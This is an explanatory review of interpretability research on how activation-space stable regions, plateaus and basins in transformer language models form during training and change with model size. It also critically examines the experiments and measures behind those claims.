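# How activation-space structure in neural networks changes during training and with model scale

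## Activation space and the ways it can be divided

The activation space of a trained language model appears to divide into regions where the model's output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries where it changes fast. Models with random weights show no such regions. The boundaries sharpen during training and are sharper in larger models.

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one of its layers for one position in its input. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) reported initial results about this space from experiments on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

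### One prompt through a transformer

Janiak and colleagues ran the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" through Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Qwen2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in detail. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. We assume here that each of the ten words is one token. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of 896 numbers for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary.

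From then on each of the ten positions carries its own running vector of 896 numbers, the residual stream. Twenty-four layers follow, and each of them adds to the vector twice:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Only attention moves information between positions. At "very", it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies transformed copies of their vectors by those weights, and adds the sum to the stream. This is how information about the house and the street can reach the last position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. In its plain form it computes g(x W_in) W_out, where W_in and W_out are matrices learned in training. W_in maps the vector to a larger set of units (4,864 in this model), g transforms each unit's value nonlinearly, and W_out maps the result back to 896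 numbers. The simplest choice for g is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with a positive value is "on". GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and Qwen2 has an extra set of units, called gates, whose values multiply those of the others.

A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length before each block. Activations therefore lie close to the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and some experimenters move them along arcs instead of straight lines.

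After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector at "very" into 151,936 scores called logits, one per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) converts the logits to probabilities, and the most probable next token is "quiet". If the prompt ends in "in" instead of "very", the top prediction is "a". The two prompts give two different points in the 896-dimensional space after the first layer, and most of the experiments on stable regions measure how the output changes between two such points.

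### Checkpoints and the two senses of scale

A model's weights start as random numbers, which is called random initialisation. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI has made checkpoints of its OLMo models public, and Janiak and colleagues used them to draw slices of activation space at 0, 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion training tokens.

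"Scale" can mean the number of training tokens or the number of parameters. Experimenters can study the effect of tokens by following one network through training, but to study the effect of parameters they compare separate finished models, which differ in more than size. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, but their vectors contain 1,536 and 3,584 numbers respectively, whereas OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B and is also twice as wide. In both families, the smaller models use one matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the 7B model uses two. A sharper boundary in the larger model could therefore come from width, depth or some other difference, and two or three model sizes are too few to determine which.

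### How to measure a change in the output

The basic tool is activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces the activation at some layer during the forward pass and runs the remaining layers on the replacement. If the layer computed (0.2, −1.0) and the experimenter replaces it with (0.3, −1.0), any difference in the output is caused by the 0.1 increase in the first coordinate.

Janiak and colleagues compared outputs using the L2 distance, or straight-line distance. Between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 5, 6), for example, it is √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5. They took the activations A and B of two prompts, patched in A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and recorded the distance d(α) between the patched output and the output for A. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve that goes from 0 to 1. A flat stretch in the curve is an activation plateau, and the curve's maximum slope measures how sharp the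 boundary is. If the output moved steadily from one prompt's output to the other's, the slope would be 1 throughout.

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), which had earlier reported such plateaus in GPT-2, relied mainly on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after patching. For probabilities p before and q after, this is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens. If two tokens go from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. Heimersheim and Mendel counted a plateau as left when the divergence passed 0.5, so this example is just past that threshold. KL divergence can disagree with the L2 distance between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the L2 distance but not the probabilities, and so not the KL divergence.

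The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and it describes sensitivity at a single point. For a function that turns (a, b) into (3a, a + b), the Jacobian has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), so raising a by 0.01 raises the outputs by 0.03 and 0.01. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, condensed the matrix into one number by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which in this example is √11, or about 3.3.

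### Polytopes, stable regions, basins and clusters

The on-off pattern of a network's units divides its input space into polytopes. In a ReLU network, each first-layer unit has a flat boundary in the input space and is on to one side of it and off to the other. Two units whose boundaries cross make four polytopes. Within each polytope the pattern is fixed, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) label each polytope with a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which units are on. N units allow up to 2^N codes. Two polytopes that share a boundary normally differ in one digit, so they usually transform their contents in nearly the same way. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a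 pattern always form a convex polytope. With GELU, the boundaries are soft and the description is approximate, and researchers count a unit as on when its output exceeds zero.

A stable region is a part of activation space within which moving the activation changes the model's output little, regardless of which units switch on or off along the way. The definition doesn't specify how small the change must be, which matters when counting regions or measuring their size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, supply a working threshold. They rotate an activation towards each of two chosen directions in turn and record the largest output change for each. They consider the plateau of little change broken once the output change exceeds half the smaller of these two maximums.

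Attracting basins are defined by how the next layers change the distances between activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) send a circle of points, centred on the origin and passing through a chosen activation, into a block of layers and measure how fast the output moves as the angle changes. The block packs neighbouring points together where the output moves slowly and stretches them apart where it moves fast. A basin is a stretch of low speed between peaks, so its points are compressed relative to their surroundings but need not end up closer together than they began. The block may be only a few layers in the middle of the model. If it runs to the last layer, low speed along a path is nearly the same observation as a plateau in the output.

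Clusters are groups of activations that lie near one another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, whose activations lie close together because different cats share properties such as furriness and pointed ears. When Black and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on activations from GPT-2's MLP blocks, most of the clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as DNA strings. Clusters depend on the text and on the layers before the point of measurement, whereas stable regions depend on the layers after it, and an experimenter can map them with vectors that no text produced.

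A drawing in two dimensions shows how far these can come apart. Let activation space be a sheet of paper ten units wide, with x running from left to right and y upwards, and let two ReLU units produce the output

f(x, y) = 5·max(0, x − 4.9) − 5·max(0, x − 5.1).

The output is 0 left of x = 4.9 and 1 right of x = 5.1, and it rises in between. If we add eighteen more units whose boundaries cross the sheet at all angles but which barely affect the output, the twenty lines cut the sheet into as many as 210 polytopes, but there are still only two stable regions. Along a straight path from left to right, the maximum slope is about 50. Real models show a similar disproportion. Along a path between two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues saw what looked like a single stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. They counted gates only in the last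 layer and compared only the two ends of the path, so the path must cross at least that many polytope walls.

Activations can form separate clusters without the output changing sharply between them. Suppose the lines are removed from the sheet, and activations from real text form two tight clusters, at x = 2 and x = 8. If the output is x/10, it rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 between the clusters, with no sharp boundary anywhere. The output might not even distinguish the clusters. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) gives a short proof that a later layer can map two well-separated groups of activations to the same output, for instance if its weights are all zero. Basins can be misleading in the same way. If a layer squeezed points towards x = 2 and x = 8 and stretched the strip between them, but later layers used only y, the sheet would have two basins and the output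 would not depend on x.

### Features as directions

Much of the research into what activations mean relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input such as gender or sentiment, as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) connect the hypothesis's popularity to an early finding that the word vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. Researchers usually take the direction to identify the feature and the distance along it to measure how strongly the feature is present.

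A space of 896 dimensions has room for only 896 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that must let their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of features one layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, provided that few features are active at once.

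Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and the result of a test can depend on how the experimenter defines the feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

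Flat regions with sharp edges fit poorly with the idea that distance along a direction measures strength. If moving 40% of the way along the male-to-female vector left the output almost unchanged and moving 60% changed it almost completely, the later layers would be treating gender as more nearly binary than continuous. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise this question for continuous features in general. Plateaus do not refute the linear representation hypothesis, though, because it is about where activations lie, not how later layers respond to them. Lee and colleagues also point out that the main theoretical arguments for linear representations apply only to the last layer. A single matrix maps that layer to the logits, so no plateau can form in them. Janiak and colleagues, by contrast, found stable regions when they patched after the first layer, where activations still had to pass through all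 the later nonlinearities.

A list of feature directions may not completely describe an activation. Black and colleagues had already argued that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range, since scaling up the activation for a picture of a cougar changed the classifier's answer to "cheetah". In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. The autoencoder may have found the wrong directions, or the right ones may also need to occur in the right combinations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see plateaus as support for feature directions because, in six recent models, the plateau ended sooner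 along a candidate feature direction than along a mixture of two.

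## Interpolation between prompts across checkpoints and model sizes

The direct evidence that stable regions form during training and sharpen with model size comes from one short paper, which Janiak and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. They interpolated between prompts in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B at successive checkpoints, and in fully trained OLMo and Qwen2 models of several sizes.

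### The experiment step by step

In the interpolation described in the previous section, the activations A and B are the residual stream vectors at the last token of two prompts, p_A and p_B, after the first layer. The model runs on p_A with the blend of A and B in place of A. The distance d(α) compares the last-token vectors after the last layer, before the unembedding.

Every position except the last keeps the content of p_A throughout. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, the run at α = 1 is identical to an ordinary run on p_B. If the prompts are unrelated, the last position at α = 1 holds the vector from p_B, but the later attention layers still attend to the text of p_A. After a single layer, a vector probably still reflects its own token more than the text before it, so a path between two unrelated prompts may mostly be a path between their last tokens.

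The path is straight, whereas activations lie near the surface of a sphere. The paper argues that most points on such a path stay close to the sphere. That holds if A and B point in similar directions, but if they are perpendicular and both have length 1, the midpoint has length 0.71. The normalisation step rescales each block's input but not the stream itself, so each block's addition is larger relative to the shortened vector. This could cause some of the extra sensitivity in the middle of a path. It can't be the whole explanation, because the geometry is the same in models with random weights, and they show no jump.

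For their main measurements, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on Project Gutenberg, which they expected most language models to have seen in training. The prompts begin and end in mid-sentence, and many contain line breaks.

### What the maximum slope measures

The relative distance d(α)/d(1) has an average slope of 1, so its maximum slope is at least 1. If the curve rises from 0 to 1 within one tenth of the path and is flat elsewhere, its slope over that tenth is 1/0.1 = 10.

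The grid limits the slope that can be measured. The 50 evenly spaced values of α are 1/49 apart, so a curve that rises from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring values has a measured slope of 49, however narrow the actual jump is. Only a curve that overshoots 1 and comes back down could exceed this limit.

The maximum slope doesn't capture the direction in which the output moves, because d(α) records only the output's distance from A's output. Suppose the output has two coordinates and moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (5, 0). The distance from the start is 5 at both later points, so the curve can be flat between them even though the output has moved by about 4.5. A flat stretch near A means that the output hardly changes, but a flat stretch near B is weaker evidence of this.

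The measure also doesn't account for the length of the path. In the previous section's drawing of a sheet, the boundary is 0.2 units wide and a path of ten units has a maximum slope of about 50. A path half as long across the same boundary would have a maximum slope of about 25. Training changes the first layer as well as the later ones, so it could raise the maximum slope just by moving A and B further apart. The paper gives no distances between A and B that would rule this out.

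Dividing by d(1) removes the absolute size of the change. If a path stays inside a stable region, d(1) is small, but the relative curve still climbs from 0 to 1 and may look just like the curve of a model with no stable regions.

### Similar and dissimilar prompts

The simplest demonstration uses six pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues wrote themselves. Pair D1 is the one about the house at the end of the street, with "very" or "in" as the last word. As α rises for this pair in Qwen2-0.5B, the relative distance stays almost flat, jumps, and then stays almost flat again. The curve has the same shape for two other dissimilar pairs. In one, the model predicts "late" after "realized he was" and "been" after "realized he had". In the other, it predicts "mom" after "to call her" and a full stop after "to call him".

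A jump in the distance between two 896-dimensional vectors need not mean that the prediction has changed, so the experiment also measured the difference between the logits of the two top predictions, which for D1 are "a" and "quiet". After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, this difference follows much the same course as the distance, so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts. The softmax, which turns steady changes in logits into S-shaped changes in probability, cannot have caused the jump, because it is applied after the logits are computed.

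The pair S1 consists of "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" in place of "mist". The curve for this pair is close to a straight line, as it is for two other pairs of similar prompts, one of which swaps "breathtaking" for "spectacular". The paper's interpretation is that similar prompts share a stable region and dissimilar ones do not.

That may be right, but the shape of the curve cannot establish it. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough path, so if the activations for "mist" and "dust" are close together after the first layer, the curve would be nearly straight whether or not the model has stable regions. A small d(1) compared with that of the dissimilar pairs would be evidence for a shared region, but the relative curves do not show this.

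Janiak and colleagues also sorted pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B by maximum slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs above 10 had different last tokens. They present this as support for the link between stable regions and meaning, but the examples they print fit a link with the last token better. In one low-slope pair, the passages end "If one moved, the" and "No more; the", and have little in common except the word "the". In about two thirds of the high-slope examples, only one prompt ends in a line break. Those paths may cross a boundary between formatting and prose, which is a cruder distinction than one between two meanings.

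Slopes above 10 also lie in the long right tail of the distribution for Qwen2-0.5B, and the paper attributes this tail to pairs that cross a boundary. This implies that most unrelated pairs in the smallest model either share a region or are separated by a fairly soft boundary.

In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompt pairs is smaller. The suggested reason is that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" could lie on opposite sides of a boundary in Qwen2-7B but share a region in Qwen2-0.5B. That would fit with larger models having more regions. It would also mean that the clear contrast between D1 and S1 is specific to the smallest model.

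### The effect of training

Janiak and colleagues ran the 1,000 pairs through training checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. At random initialisation, the median curves are close to straight lines. With more training tokens, the curves become flatter at both ends and steeper in between, and the median maximum slope rises. The rise levels off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The paper plots the medians with the 25th and 75th percentiles but does not tabulate the values.

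The comparison across checkpoints is better evidence than the comparison between model sizes. The architecture stays the same within a training run, so the sharpening must come from changes in the weights. It appears in both models, but the evidence for each comes from a single training run. The models also differ in much besides their number of parameters, so the difference in when the sharpening levels off may not be due to size.

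The curves are straight at initialisation because the random network's layers add little to the residual stream. If they added nothing, the output would be the patched vector itself, d(α) would equal α‖B − A‖, and the slope would be exactly 1.

A different choice of random weights might therefore give a different starting curve from the straight ones in the OLMo models. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) built 156 untrained transformers by filling the layers of existing models with random numbers at scales from 0.005 to 1. In most networks with small random weights, the vectors of the tokens within a document drew together relative to the distance between documents. In most networks with large weights, different documents became hard to tell apart. The researchers did not interpolate between prompts, but their results show that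 untrained transformers can transform activations in opposite ways depending on the size of their weights.

### More regions or sharper boundaries

The median of the maximum slope can rise without any boundary becoming sharper. Suppose every path across a boundary has a maximum slope of 10 and all other paths have a maximum slope of 1. If 40% of the pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary, the median is 1. If new regions form and the share rises to 60%, the median becomes 10, although each boundary is as sharp as before. Other percentiles would partly reveal such a shift, since the 75th percentile is 10 both before and after.

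Janiak and colleagues mention both possibilities, more regions and better-defined boundaries. They also mention that the jumps might be scattered along the path early in training and later gather at similar values of α. This would not affect the maximum slope, because they compute it for each pair before taking the median. The effect on the median curves should also be small. For example, if three rising curves of the same shape jump at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their median is the middle curve, while their mean rises in three steps.

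To tell new regions from sharper boundaries, they drew two-dimensional slices of activation space in OLMo-7B. Each slice is the plane through the activations A, B and C of three prompts. A point in it has the form

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point on the line through A and B that is nearest to C. A therefore sits at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), while C has β = 1. Both coordinates run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice also covers some of the space around the three activations.

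The colour of each point shows which of the three outputs it resembles. For the red component, the experimenters patch X into the first prompt, measure the distance between the patched output and that prompt's normal output, divide by the largest such distance in the slice, and subtract the quotient from 1. A point that leaves the first prompt's output unchanged therefore gets the maximum red value. The green and blue components are calculated the same way for the second and third prompts. A stable region appears as a patch of solid colour, and a boundary appears as a line where the colour changes.

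In the slice for the untrained model, the colours blend smoothly. In the four later slices, from 50 billion to 2,750 billion tokens, patches of solid colour emerge and the edges between them grow sharper. This is good evidence that boundaries sharpen, because the reader can follow the edge between two patches from one checkpoint to the next. The slices also show that the flat stretches extend in more directions than the line between two activations.

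The evidence for new regions is weaker. Some of the eighteen additional slices in the paper's appendix, one in particular, hint that existing regions split during training. But the first layer changes between checkpoints, so A, B and C move, and the plane moves with them. A region that already existed elsewhere in the 4,096-dimensional space could enter the plane and look new. The colours are also relative, because each distance is divided by the largest in its slice. A boundary too faint to see at 251 billion tokens could become visible at 796 billion because the rest of the slice has changed. Janiak and colleagues leave a direct estimate of the number and size of the regions to future work.

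The slices are also little help in determining when regions first appear, because the first one after initialisation is at 50 billion tokens, and by then a model has already learned a great deal about which words follow which.

### The effect of model size

In both families, larger models have a sharper median curve and a higher median maximum slope. The table shows what else changes with the number of parameters.

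| Model | Layers after the patch | Length of the residual vector | MLP units per layer | Same matrix for embedding and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15 | 2,048 | 8,192 | Yes |
| OLMo-7B | 31 | 4,096 | 11,008 | No |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 23 | 896 | 4,864 | Yes |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27 | 1,536 | 8,960 | Yes |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 3,584 | 18,944 | No |

Depth is the most obvious alternative explanation to size, since each layer after the patch could sharpen the transition a little further. One of the paper's checks is consistent with this, because patching Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first gives smoother curves, although a clear jump remains. But depth cannot explain any sharpening between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have the same number of layers.

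Those two models differ in width and in whether they use one matrix or two for embedding and unembedding. The second difference could matter because the patch comes only one layer after the embedding. When one matrix does both jobs, training has to find vectors that work both as inputs and for scoring outputs, which may change the distance between A and B. Only the step from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-1.5B keeps the shared matrix, and it adds four layers and widens the vector. No two of the five models differ in just one of these respects.

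Larger models may also show more sharp transitions because they are more confident. They predict text better and can more often put most of the probability on one token. If sharp transitions arise wherever two confident predictions conflict, confidence alone would produce more of them in larger models and at later checkpoints. An experimenter could test this by comparing only prompt pairs on which the small and large models are equally confident. If the larger model still had the higher slope, confidence would not be the explanation. The paper does not make this comparison.

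The difference in transition sharpness between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B holds under any of these alternative explanations. But predicting how sharp the transitions will be in a model with 70 billion parameters requires knowing which property is responsible, because a designer can add width without adding depth.

### Interpolating the input instead

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, used a related measure on six fully trained models. Janiak and colleagues patched an activation after the first layer, whereas Marro and colleagues blended the embeddings of two words before it. They moved from one question, such as "Can apples be eaten raw?", to another, such as "Can bananas be eaten raw?", in 40 steps and recorded the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They did this for 50 pairs of objects with four properties each, which gave 200 comparisons.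 For each comparison, they divided the steepest change in the score by the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

| Model | Average steepest change | Share of comparisons included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.96 | 74% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.09 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.40 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.45 | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.01 | 34% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 9.28 | 34% |

For a score that only rises or only falls, this number means the same as the maximum slope, so a value of 5 corresponds to all the change happening in a fifth of the path. The table shows sharp transitions in several more families of models, but the models could produce these values by being confident, without having any stable regions. This is because Marro and colleagues measured the probabilities of words, and the softmax produces sharp transitions by itself. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and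 the difference between their logits moves steadily from −10 to +10. The probability of "yes" then has a maximum slope of 5, even though the logits have no plateau anywhere. A steady change from −18 to +18 gives a maximum slope of 9.

The average also mixes questions whose right answer differs between the two ends of the path with questions whose right answer is the same, because half of the properties belong to both objects or to neither. When the answer is the same, the score may barely change, and dividing by its tiny range magnifies small fluctuations.

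The two largest models have the two highest values, but this may be due to the questions that were compared rather than to size. Marro and colleagues left out every pair whose two versions had different numbers of tokens, which removed about two thirds of the comparisons for both of these models. The six models also come from different families and generations. The study includes no checkpoints, so it does not show how the values change during training.

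One of its findings complicates the picture of a single jump between two plateaus. In 21% of the comparisons, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point on the path was at least 0.05 outside the range of its two endpoint values. In another test, Llama 3 was asked for the most common colour of a blend of apples and bananas, and its answer partway along the path was "green". A path between two activations could likewise pass through a third stable region, which the curve of d(α) might not reveal because it only measures the distance from the output at one end.

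### The disagreement over Gemma

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but do not name the version of Gemma or describe how its curves differed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used Gemma-2-9B as their main example of a model with plateaus, and Heimersheim is an author of both papers.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The later one keeps the activation's length constant and rotates it towards a chosen direction, such as one for gender or wealth, rather than towards a second prompt's activation. It can therefore find a plateau around the starting activation without showing that a second plateau exists. It also measures the output one layer earlier, because the vector after the last layer, which the earlier experiment used, is known to behave atypically.

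If the last layer is the cause, Gemma may have stable regions that the straight-line distance after that layer doesn't show. A few coordinates with very large values could dominate the distance while having little effect on the prediction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that their main result also held when they compared the model's final probabilities, which depend on the last layer. This suggests that any problem is in the raw distance, not in the predictions.

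Gemma does not stand out in the figures from Marro and colleagues either. Both of its versions score slightly above Llama 3 8B. The text describes Gemma 2 as one of the models with higher values, but Mistral and Phi 3 score well above it. No data have yet been published to support the report that Gemma is an exception. Repeating the original experiment on Gemma-2-9B, with measurements after the last layer and one layer earlier, would show whether the choice of layer explains the reported result.

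### Later work on other checkpoints

No one seems to have published a repeat of the checkpoint experiment on OLMo 2, OLMo 3 or Pythia. Finlayson and colleagues find attracting basins in OLMo 3 7B, among other models, but they examine only the fully trained version.

The nearest result comes from Song and colleagues, who followed Pythia-1.4B through training. They describe each document at each layer with two numbers: how far the document's average activation lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread within the document, and how many directions that spread covers. Across layers, these numbers trace a path on a plane. In the eight trained models they studied, the paths all enter the same small area and stay there, while in untrained networks they drift away from it. Over the training of Pythia-1.4B, the flow near that area changes from non-contracting to contracting, so paths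 that start from somewhat different values move closer together.

This resembles basin formation, but the points that converge are summaries of whole documents, each a pair of numbers. Two documents can have the same pair while their activations lie in entirely different parts of the space. The result supports the general idea that training changes how layers treat nearby inputs, but it does not test whether the output stays the same after a small change to one activation.

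The checkpoints needed to repeat the experiment properly are public. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion. Each family would allow a further comparison across three sizes. Early training can also be studied. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from the first 76 billion tokens, starting with the untrained model. More than twenty of them fall between the first two OLMo-7B slices, the interval in which the first solid patches of colour appear.

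OLMo-2-7B is less suitable for studying the start of training. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), its first public checkpoint comes at 0.63 billion tokens and there is none at initialisation, so an experimenter would have to generate random weights to obtain the starting curve. Straight paths may also cause problems. Finlayson and colleagues switched to circular paths after straight ones proved difficult in models that normalise what each block adds to the stream. Their straight paths extended to very long vectors, which in such models are so much larger than the additions that the layers do little more than pass them on with a constant added. A straight path between two real activations never contains a vector longer than the longer of the two, so the original method might avoid the problem.

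## Perturbation tests of real and synthetic activations

The paths in the previous section all started at activations a model had computed from text. Their flat stretches could mean that trained models treat such activations differently from other vectors, or they could occur around almost any point in the space. To test this, researchers apply the same perturbations to real activations and to synthetic ones, which are statistically similar but don't come from text. The experiments below all use fully trained models, so they show what training produced but not when it developed.

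### Real and random starting points in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and residual vectors of 768 numbers. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer, starting from either the real activation or a random vector. They then moved this starting point in a random direction and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the move.

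In one version they rotated the starting vector a towards a perpendicular unit vector u while keeping its length constant:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Rotating an activation by 40 degrees keeps 77% of the original vector (cos 40° = 0.77) and adds an unrelated component 64% as long as the original (sin 40° = 0.64). The divergence barely changed until about this angle when the starting point was a real activation, but rose immediately when it was random.

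KL divergence makes a plateau look flatter than it is, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change. If two tokens start at 50% each, a shift of 5 percentage points gives a divergence of 0.005 and a shift of 10 points gives 0.02. Giglemiani and colleagues found a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the activation just before the unembedding, where no layers remain that could create a plateau. When they measured L2 distance after the last layer instead, the curve sloped gently before the jump.

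The shape of the KL curve is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the difference between real and random starting points is harder to attribute to the softmax or the KL divergence. Heimersheim reported in the comments on the post that this difference disappeared when the perturbation was applied at the twelfth layer instead of the second. It should have remained if either had caused it.

One reader objected that plateaus should be expected in any model that predicts well. Many slightly different inputs require the same answer, so a good model must give nearly the same output for nearby activations. Good prediction doesn't require this consistency around vectors that never occur. Heimersheim accepted this as a reasonable expectation but replied that it does not explain how the model becomes insensitive to small changes. Given this objection, a difference between real and random starting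 points is evidence that training shaped the response around real activations, but many mechanisms could have produced it.

### Why the covariance of the random vectors matters

The easiest random vector to generate is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations are far from isotropic, since they vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The covariance matrix describes this variation by measuring how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

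Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to directions with realistic covariance. They therefore drew their random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. To see how isotropic perturbations could mislead, suppose that most of the variation in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations lay in 20 directions, and that the later layers responded mainly to those. An isotropic perturbation would put on average only 20/768 of its squared length, or 2.6%, into those 20 directions. The output would hardly change, and an experimenter could mistake this for a plateau.

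Matching the mean and covariance also makes the random starting points a fairer comparison. An isotropic vector would differ so obviously from real activations that a different response to it would mean little. But other differences remain. A normal distribution has a single peak, while real activations form clusters, so many random draws probably land in gaps where text never produces activations. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their plateau result might just show that GPT-2 behaves strangely outside its usual range of activations.

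### The claim about sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also started from a real activation and moved towards either another real activation or a random vector with matching covariance. The plateau ended sooner when they moved towards the real activation. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to directions made of genuine features, because the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features.

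Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from an activation x towards a target t gives x + α(t − x), which equals (1 − α)x + αt, so half of x is gone halfway along the path. The output may therefore change because the model has lost the information in x, regardless of t's properties.

To remove this effect, Lee and Heimersheim added the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, which leaves x in place. They made these directions, which they called mixtures, from pairs of real activations and from pairs of random vectors with matching covariance. They perturbed GPT-2 small after the sixth layer, at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence. The directions that subtract x had larger effects than the mixtures. Real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect, and both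 had larger effects than isotropic directions. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result about directions.

The new experiment weakens the claim but does not fully explain the original result. Both of the original directions subtract x, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why real targets had the larger effect. It may also matter that a path towards a mixture ends at a vector that no text produced. If real activations sit in their own stable regions, a path towards one must cross a boundary to reach it. Averaging over two million tokens can also hide where individual curves jump. In a forum version of the paper, the extra effect of subtracting x is minimal when measured by L2 distance at the last layer instead of KL divergence.

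The plateau result is less vulnerable to this criticism because it compares starting points instead of directions. Later experiments with a better stand-in for features again supported the idea that some directions are special. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports that three models from different families responded much more strongly to contrastive directions, such as the average difference between activations for English and Mandarin text, than to random ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added a stricter baseline, the average of 30 differences between randomly paired real activations. Unlike these baseline directions, candidate feature directions were privileged over mixtures of themselves.

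### Activations assembled from autoencoder features

A random vector with the right covariance contains no features in particular, so a more demanding imitation would contain features in realistic numbers and strengths. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, offer a way to build one. The encoder of such a network converts an activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

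x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction learned in training, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many non-zero numbers in the list. The numbers in the list are called latents, and many of them respond to a recognisable property of the text. An autoencoder for GPT-2 may have about 20,000 latents, of which about 21 are active in a typical activation. On average, the strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent strength and the second strongest for about 10%.

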